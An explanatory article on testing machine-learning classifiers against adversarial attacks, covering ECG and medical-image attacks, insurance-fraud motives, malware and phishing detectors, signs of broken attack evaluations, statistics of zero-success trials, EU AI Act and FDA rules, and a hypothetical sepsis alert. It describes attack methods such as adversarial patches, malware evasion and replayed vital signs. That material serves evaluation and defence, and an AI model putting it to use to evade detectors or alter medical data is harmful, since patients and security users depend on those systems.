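The diversified group was no more accurate under attack than the ordinary one, but it marked a larger share of its wrong answers as uncertain. At a budget of 50, that share was 67%, compared with 17% for the ordinary group, averaged over all thresholds for "uncertain". Its value therefore depends on having a doctor available to review the flagged traces. An adaptive attacker would also try to make the networks agree on the wrong answer.

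Adversarial training kept far more answers correct on these single-channel recordings. On a second dataset with 12 channels, it cut accuracy on unattacked recordings from 80.3% to 58.4%.

Testing a defence against many attacks helps only if someone compares the results. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) tested a redesigned and adversarially trained network on 450 of these 12-channel recordings in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. All the attacks below had a budget of 0.01, except Carlini-Wagner, which searches for the smallest successful change.

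| Disturbance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.89% |
| White noise | 84.89% |
| One-step attack | 86.67% |
| PGD | 84.89% |
| Smooth attack | 85.11% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 61.33% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 60.89% |

The momentum attack is a variant of PGD that keeps part of its previous direction at each step. It found errors on almost a quarter of the recordings, while PGD, with the same budget, did not change accuracy at all. PGD must have missed those errors, so its score is weak evidence about the network's robustness. Accuracy rose under the one-step and smooth attacks, which is another warning that the search is not working. The paper's main robustness score for this dataset, 83.01%, nevertheless comes from the PGD runs.

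### Three imaging tasks and a financial motive

An attacker can hide changes more easily in a medical image than in a single ECG trace, because small changes spread over thousands of pixels are hard to see. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues used public data to build three classifiers, which detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. The table gives their accuracy with and without an attack.

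| Test | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The patch is a visible, sticker-like pattern that works on any image, and an attacker could in principle attach it to a camera lens. The last row shows a control, which covered part of the picture with a piece of another patient's image instead. This hurt the classifier's performance somewhat, but far less than the patch did.

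*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, discusses who would want to attack a medical classifier. US doctors often earn more by performing more procedures, and insurers use software to decide which claims to pay. Some providers already bill for a more expensive service than they performed, while others choose carefully among accurate codes. For example, a medical society's website advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, but to list the component diseases instead, because insurers were likely to refuse a claim for the syndrome.

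Finlayson and colleagues expect similar behaviour if insurers start asking for images. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a classifier calls it malignant. A dishonest dermatologist might first send pictures of another patient's melanoma, then switch to adversarial noise once the insurer began checking whose mole it was. A company running a drug trial could also alter the scans taken after treatment. They say that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in healthcare.

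### Why not alter the report instead?

Someone who can alter a scan can often also alter the report or the claim, or send a different patient's scan, and none of these requires knowledge of machine learning. According to the 2018 paper, an insurer could catch a swapped scan by comparing it with the patient's earlier images and with images from past claims, because retinas, X-rays and skin are often as individual as fingerprints. Adversarial noise would pass both checks because the image still shows the right patient. A false report would also fail if the insurer ran its own classifier on the image.

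Finlayson (2019) argues in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* that many doctors who would never submit a fake image might be comfortable rotating a real one or choosing the most favourable of several. He also concedes that he could find no insurer or regulator using image classifiers for approvals at the time, and he considers attacks meant to injure patients unlikely.

The reply works where the classifier independently checks the person who supplies the image, but not where it only advises the doctor who writes the report, since that doctor can ignore it. It also changes what a tester should try. If the most likely manipulation is a tilted camera or a selective choice of pictures, a test limited to invisible pixel noise will miss it. The *Science* article proposes storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, but this safeguard will miss it too, because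 the fingerprint reveals only later changes.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objects to calling all of this an attack. He argues that adversarial examples resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the article's recommendations may do more harm than good. The article itself includes a hypothetical case in which a doctor words a record so that an algorithm will approve a painkiller the patient badly needs.

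### How much the attacker has to know

In the black-box results above, the attacker had an advantage because the substitute model had the same design as the target. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much such similarities help. Their attacker could not query the target and had to rely on a substitute. They used retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, and limited the size of the changes to keep them visually subtle.

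The table gives the target's ROC AUC on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the one-step attack and PGD. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a lower score means a more successful attack.

| Attacker's substitute model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same training data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
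| Different design, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The "other patients" came from the same dataset, so an attacker with data from another hospital might do worse still.

Pre-training mattered even more for some tasks. Developers often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then train it on medical images. When both target and substitute had started this way and shared a design, the retinal model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning it ranked practically every healthy eye as more diseased than every diseased one. When their designs differed, the score still fell to 0.24. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models share weaknesses because they retain some of the same features. Pre-training made the attack less effective on lymph nodes, where it had not improved ordinary performance.

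The classifiers in the 2018 study were pre-trained networks of one design, so its black-box results are probably close to the best an attacker could achieve. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems disclose less about their design and avoid relying only on standard parts and public data, but they warn that giving up pre-training can reduce accuracy.

### Reading a result: 89.3% to 62.0%

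Gabriel and Yusuf's May 2026 audit, *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, shows how much a single headline figure can leave unclear. They further trained a standard pre-trained network on 600 chest X-rays and tested it on 150 others, divided equally between COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.021 cut accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0%.

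The number of correctly classified images fell from 134 to 93. If the attack corrected no wrong answers, it flipped 41 of the 134 correct ones, an attack success rate of about 31%. With a sample this small, that percentage is uncertain by several points either way. The result shows that this model misclassifies many images that differ only slightly from ordinary X-rays, and that an attacker with full access to the model can find them with one calculation.

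The 62.0% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, and the audit's figures show that the search was incomplete. Accuracy rose to 64.0% when the budget was doubled to 0.043. Every change allowed at 0.021 is also allowed at 0.043, so a thorough attack would have done at least as well with the larger budget. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* (Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the measured accuracy can depend on the attack. One of its models, which reads cross-sectional retinal scans, kept 68.65% accuracy under the one-step attack but only 36.13% under PGD with the same budget.

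The attack used the model's own gradients, but the audit does not identify who could obtain them, alter an X-ray on its way to the model and gain from the error. Gabriel and Yusuf discuss a decision-support system for health centres in Nigeria, but they attacked a network they had trained themselves.

The audit suggests that clinical systems may already be in danger in routine use, because scanner calibration, image compression and transmission faults cause changes similar in size to adversarial noise. However, it includes no test with random noise of that size. Bortsova and colleagues ran such a test by shuffling the adversarial noise among the pixels, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern. With a one-step attack at their chosen budget, the retinal model scored 0.86 without noise, 0.44 with adversarial noise and 0.85 with the shuffled version. The chest X-ray model scored 0.75,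 0.55 and 0.75. The drop therefore came from the pattern, and the *Science* article puts the probability of such a pattern arising by chance near zero. But real scanner faults also have patterns, so shuffled noise cannot replace a test with actual faults.

Gabriel and Yusuf describe their limit on brightness changes, 0.021, as 2.1% of the full range, or about five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. But they also rescaled the images before classification, dividing by roughly 0.225. If the limit applied to the rescaled values, the limit on the original scale was 0.021 × 0.225, about 0.5% of the range or roughly one step. The model would then be more fragile than the audit reports, and the comparison with scanner faults would need redoing.

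**Defences.** Blurring the attacked images lowered accuracy further, to 34.7%. The audit does not report accuracy on blurred images without an attack, so the blurring alone may explain the further drop. It also reports that three defences failed but gives results for only two, omitting those for adversarial training.

### Malicious noise, ordinary disturbances and new hospitals

A hospital choosing a model needs answers to three separate questions:

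- How often does the model fail when someone calculates the worst possible change to the digital file?
- How often does it fail when a patient moves, an electrode slips or a scanner drifts?
- How well does it work on patients and equipment from another hospital?

Answering the second question requires realistic disturbances, because the type of disturbance can matter more than its size. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* tested networks that classify ECGs converted into images. Slow drift of the whole trace lowered the F1 score by less than 0.04. Patient movement and shifting electrodes lowered it by about 0.1 for one type of image and 0.2 for the other.

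A classifier's resistance to random noise does not predict its resistance to an attack. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, white noise left accuracy unchanged, while the momentum attack with the same budget lowered it by more than 23 percentage points. The shuffled-noise results show the same difference for images.

Resistance to attacks may not carry over to new hospitals either. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, used adversarial training on a model that detects faint objects in CT scans. The training cut one attack's success rate from about 50% to 7% without harming ordinary performance. But all the scans were of the same plastic test object in the same scanner, so the study does not show whether the improvement would hold for other machines or for patients.

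Jia and Liao (2025) come closest to a direct test in *CPR*, a short paper on an ECG defence that steers the network towards the parts of the trace that reflect the heartbeat. They trained the network on one public dataset, then tested it on that dataset and, without retraining, on another. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test | Ordinary network | Defended network |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, no attack | 0.796 | 0.793 |
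| Original dataset, smooth attack | 0.532 | 0.632 |
| New dataset, no attack | 0.546 | 0.541 |
| New dataset, smooth attack | 0.392 | 0.437 |

The ordinary network's score fell by 0.25 on the new dataset, almost as much as it did under the smooth attack. The defence recovered over a third of the loss from the attack but none of the loss from the change of dataset. On the new data, the defence kept some of its protection against the attack.

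This is one defence tested on one pair of datasets, and a method designed for both problems might do better. Wiedeman and Wang expected their diversified networks to also perform better on ordinary noise and unfamiliar data, but they left those tests to future work.

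## What to check before trusting a deployed classifier

A developer who reports that a classifier withstood 99% of attacks may have tested it thoroughly or hardly at all. A buyer or regulator can usually find out which by asking for evidence in this order:

1. Name the harmful error, who gains from it, and which inputs that person can change. Ask for a written threat model that gives the attacker's control over every feature, with reasons. Missed attacks and false alarms need separate success rates, since an attacker rarely wants both.
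2. Write down the constraints and test them on genuine records that nobody used to write or learn them. Ask what share of genuine records the rules reject, overall and in unusual groups, and what share of deliberately broken records they catch. This check would have exposed the medical questionnaire's unrealistic cap on blood pressure.
3. Measure three success rates on the same inputs: every error from an unconstrained attack, only those errors that involve possible inputs, and the errors from a constraint-aware attack. Ask for the denominators, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and the number of runs that crashed or timed out.
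4. Run several constraint-aware attacks that search in different ways, including an adaptive one that targets the defence as well as the model. Ask for the settings, and for graphs of success against budget and running time.
5. Rebuild a random sample of the successful cases as real objects and send them through the whole system. Ask how many the testers could build, how many still did what the attacker wanted, and how many got through. In Gmail, a file's extension could decide whether fooling the router mattered at all.
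6. Break the results down by date and by group of patients or users.
7. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, its data or the software around it, and decide beforehand what happens if the model fails. Ask for results from the version now in use and for the record of a rehearsal of the fallback.

AI agents can already do some of this work cheaply. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave three language models a trained clinical model, patient data and a written audit specification, but no code. The audit included a one-step gradient attack, a black-box attack and a test of whether the clinical model leaks who was in its training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, for a total of $12 and $8 respectively. GPT-4o completed 11 of 18, and its failures included an arithmetic error and an empty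 report. The experiment tested whether agents can follow a specification, so someone still has to make sure the specification includes strong attacks and the right constraints.

### How a broken attack can pass for robustness

An attack may fail because the model is strong, or because the attack has a bug, a bad setting or a method that does not suit the model. Robust accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. Its attacks worked around this, for example by substituting approximate gradients, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

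Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack is broken:

- Success stays level or falls as the budget grows, as in the chest X-ray audit.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker with full access to the model could ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack.
- A one-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- Random changes work about as well as guided ones. This can also mean that the model is fragile, as with the language models that classified network traffic.

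An unconstrained attack with a very large perturbation budget should fool almost any useful model, because it can turn one input into another. A constraint-aware attack may never reach 100% success, because there may be no valid input that does what the attacker wants. Testers can therefore turn the constraints off temporarily to check that the attack code works, as long as they don't report the result as a risk.

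*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, July 2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, shows that a test can go badly wrong when the attack does not suit the model. ZOO, one of the study's black-box attacks, estimates the gradient by changing a feature very slightly and measuring how the model's loss changes. This works poorly on XGBoost, whose decision trees split each feature at fixed points. If a tree splits on whether a web address is longer than 54 characters, moving the length from 40 to 40.01 does not change the tree's output. Most of ZOO's estimates are therefore close to zero, and the attack moves in a practically random direction.

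Square Attack needs no gradient because it tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The table compares the two attacks using the study's robustness index, which is accuracy averaged over budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

| Dataset | XGBoost, no attack (accuracy) | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square | Random forest, ZOO | Random forest, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
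| Phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

XGBoost looked more robust than the random forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but the random forest did better on three of them under Square Attack. Giving ZOO more computing would not have exposed the mistake on the phishing data. ZOO already used 980 queries per record at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack, and XGBoost's index did not change when a separate test gave ZOO ten times as many steps.

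Adding another attack might not have helped either. HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's labels, gave XGBoost an index of 0.894 on HIKARI-2021. A tester who ran ZOO and HopSkipJump would have gotten two roughly equal high scores that were both wrong.

Square Attack showed that ZOO's results were misleading, but its own results don't estimate the danger from real attackers because none of these attacks enforced the domain constraints. ZOO's changes left most of XGBoost's labels unchanged but shifted how much each feature contributed to them. Security analysts often see which features contributed most to an alert, so a test of the whole system should include the explanations they rely on.

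The same researchers had used a weak attack before. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), they tested neural networks and found that PGD did less damage than the one-step attack. They noticed that this was odd and suggested that step size might partly explain it, but they also described the network-traffic results as stability, which they linked to the model's decision surface.

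Their July study varied the step size and found that it was responsible. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget, while the one-step attack used all of it. On UNSW-NB15, the index under the one-step attack was 0.713. Under PGD it was 0.761 with steps of 0.01, 0.724 with steps of 0.02 and 0.679 with steps of 0.05. PGD overtook the one-step attack once it could cover the full distance. (The paper's own explanation contains a slip, since it treats ten steps of 0.01 as reaching a budget of 0.30.)

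A reviewer can check whether an attack could have used its full perturbation budget by multiplying the number of steps by the step size. If the result is smaller than the budget, the attack could not have reached the limit unless it started away from the original input.

Another useful check is to run the attack on a model it should defeat. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, did this when MalGuise, an attack that edits working Windows programs, fooled their undefended detector only 13% of the time. The same code fooled an older detector, MalConv, more than 90% of the time, in line with earlier results, which showed that the code worked. MalGuise may still have been a poor match for the new detector, whose scores gave the search little guidance, so 13% is best read as a minimum for how often that detector can be fooled.

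### What no successes in 150 trials means

Even a working attack that never succeeds leaves some uncertainty. Suppose it fails on 150 inputs in a row. If its true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰.

Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198, or about 2%.

If an adversarial test has no successes in about 150 trials, it rules out only attack success rates above about 2%, at 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

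An evasion rate of 2% can matter a great deal. A mail filter that faces a million malicious files a day would miss 20,000 of them. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The trials are often not independent. If 150 glucose readings come from ten patients, and all the readings from one patient behave alike, the test effectively has ten trials, so its upper limit is 26% instead of 2%. The same problem arises with 150 variants of three malware families, or with one input attacked from 150 starting points.

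The 2% limit also applies only to the attack used in the test and to inputs like those tested. On the phishing data, a tester who ran ZOO on more inputs would have estimated its success rate against XGBoost more precisely, but would have been more confident in a wrong conclusion if they treated that rate as a measure of the model's overall robustness.

### Testing in time order

A random split can put malware from December in the training data and malware from the previous January in the test. A detector in real use never gets to learn from the future. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for testing malware detectors:

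- All the training samples must be older than all the test samples.
- The benign and malicious samples in each test period must date from that period. If the benign files are older, the detector may learn to recognise a file's age.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic.

They also proposed a score for performance over time, the area under the curve of monthly results. If F(k) is the F1 score in month k and the test lasts N months, the score is

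AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × sum of [F(k) + F(k + 1)] ÷ 2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

If F1 falls from 90 to 70 to 50 over three months, the averages for each pair of adjacent months are 80 and 60, and AUT (area under time) is the mean of those, 70. A detector that scores 70 every month has the same AUT but is probably safer to keep using, so reviewers should ask for the monthly figures too.

Regular retraining can slow the decline, but an attacker may still evade the updated model. Li and colleagues tested this with AdvDA, a detector that turns Windows programs into images and classifies them with a neural network. Each update combined malware from March to May 2024 with 500 labelled malicious and benign files from the latest month. They then tested the detector on the following month's files, and repeated this for five months. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families were new.

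The researchers compared MalGuise with PGD, which here changes the image, and the result need not correspond to a working program. They also trained versions of the detector on examples from each attack. The table gives average success rates, using the smaller of two budgets for PGD.

| Examples added in training | PGD | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| PGD | 3.2% in the best version | Similar or higher in most tests |
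| MalGuise, latest malware only | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, older and latest malware | 100% | 3.2% |

Robustness did not carry over between the attacks, and it carried over poorly even between different sizes of change within the same attack. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the best detector trained on small PGD changes failed 70% of the time against changes four times as large, compared with 9% for a detector trained on the larger changes.

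The MalGuise column matters more to a buyer worried about working malware. The detectors in the last row caught 32% to 44% less unaltered malware than the undefended one, even though that row looks best. Each update also took 18.4 hours, compared with 0.76 hours when the researchers attacked only the latest malware. Lowering one attack's success from 5.1% to 3.2% would not justify losing so much ordinary detection.

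The researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught. Testing every version on the same files makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the borderline files that are probably easiest to hide. The restriction also made some tests very small. One September test used 54 files, so even if no attack succeeded, the true success rate could be about 5%.

The study trains on older malware than it tests on, as TESSERACT requires, but it doesn't meet TESSERACT's requirement that malicious and benign files come from the same period. The benign files had no dates, so the researchers assumed that benign software does not change. Their results therefore can't show whether false alarms would increase over time.

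A model needs to be retested after it is hardened. When Rajhans and Khawarey trained XGBoost on examples from Square Attack, its index under that attack on the phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755. The same training lowered the random forest's index from 0.769 to 0.720.

### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act and guidance from the US FDA both leave the developer to choose the test attacks, the constraints and the perturbation budget. Neither sets a maximum success rate for attacks on a classifier.

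The AI Act became law in 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its robustness provision, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to make a system robust. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and, under Article 13, the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the developer tested.

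Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in one paragraph and attacks in another, which roughly matches the distinction between natural and adversarial causes of failure in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The paragraph on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a clinic that has permission to use a system and submits the most favourable of several scans. A developer who tests only for outside hackers could comply with the paragraph and still miss that kind of manipulation.

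None of this binds developers yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most spam filters and malware detectors probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

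In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a section of Annex I with lighter duties under the Act, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). But the July regulation moved only machinery. The law firm Taylor Wessing likewise concluded, from the political agreement in May, that AI-enabled medical devices remain under the high-risk rules.

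Harmonised standards should eventually give developers more detail, and the Act presumes that a system which meets them complies with the matching requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others were still in development.

The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on updates to AI-enabled devices, though it is not legally enforceable. Such a plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. A hospital could ask to see the plan and check whether the assessment includes testing against attacks.

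Broader advice on AI-enabled devices has taken longer. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a draft that covers a product's whole life. The draft lists evasion and data poisoning among the threats to AI devices. In early 2026, it was still on an FDA list of guidance to finalise. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI remains among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

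Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, provide updates and supply a list of software components. These requirements would help with a vulnerable wireless link or an outdated camera computer, but they don't specify a test for the classifier.

NIST's report on adversarial machine learning gives voluntary guidance. It advises developers to test defences against strong adaptive attacks and warns that defences such as adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. It comes closer to describing a testing method than Article 15 or the FDA guidance does, but it leaves practitioners to account for the constraints of their own fields.

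### A hypothetical sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads vital signs and laboratory results every hour and warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis. The figures in this example are invented.

The most harmful error is a missed case of sepsis. In the hospital's threat model, an extortionist has broken into the network linking the bedside monitors. This attacker could alter heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen readings, but not the patient's age or laboratory results, which travel through a separate system. The classifier would need a separate test if insurers paid more for treating sepsis, because a dishonest hospital might then want false alerts instead, and its staff could change almost every input.

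One proposed constraint requires the pulse measured at the finger to be within ten beats a minute of the heart rate from the ECG. On held-out genuine records, the rule rejects 0.4% overall but 9% of those from patients with atrial fibrillation, whose weaker heartbeats may not reach the finger. The developers loosen the rule for these patients. They must also be careful in limiting how fast a reading can change, because sepsis can cause rapid changes and a strict limit could reject readings from the patients who most need the alert.

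The software correctly warned about 200 patients in the test data. An unconstrained attack suppressed 170 of those warnings (85%), but it used possible readings in only 8 of those cases (4% of the 200). A constraint-aware gradient attack suppressed 60 warnings and crashed on 14 others, so its success rate is 30% if the crashes count as failures and 37% if they count as successes.

The testers then suppress 45 warnings with a genetic search that also avoids the anomaly detector, and 90 by replaying the same patient's readings from a healthier day, which requires no gradient. At least one of the constraint-aware methods works on 110 of the 200 patients, or 55%. Reporting only the gradient attack's 30% would have missed nearly half of the patients at risk.

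Next, the testers pick 30 of those 110 cases at random and run them through a patient simulator, a real monitor and a test copy of the records system. In 12 cases, a nurse still gets a warning, usually from a separate rule based on laboratory results. In the other 18 (60%), the nurse gets no warning. This suggests that an attacker could block every warning for about 33% of the patients (60% of 55%), though a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error.

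The breakdown by month shows that after the hospital changed its laboratory equipment, the alert missed more cases even without an attack. The breakdown by group shows that attacks silenced the warnings for 8 of 9 transplant patients. Drugs that suppress the immune system can hide a fever, so the alert may depend more on the readings that the attacker controls. Nine patients are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is a good reason to test the alert on more transplant patients.

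The hospital's contract requires the testers to rerun the stored cases and search for new ones whenever the supplier updates the model or the hospital replaces its monitors. If readings are missing or suspicious, the screen will show "no assessment" instead of "low risk", and nurses will check the patient with their own measurements.

On these results, the hospital could reasonably use the alert in addition to its routine checks. If an attacker silenced it, patients would then be about as safe as they were before the hospital bought it, provided nurses had not come to rely on it. The hospital should not check patients less often because of the alert.
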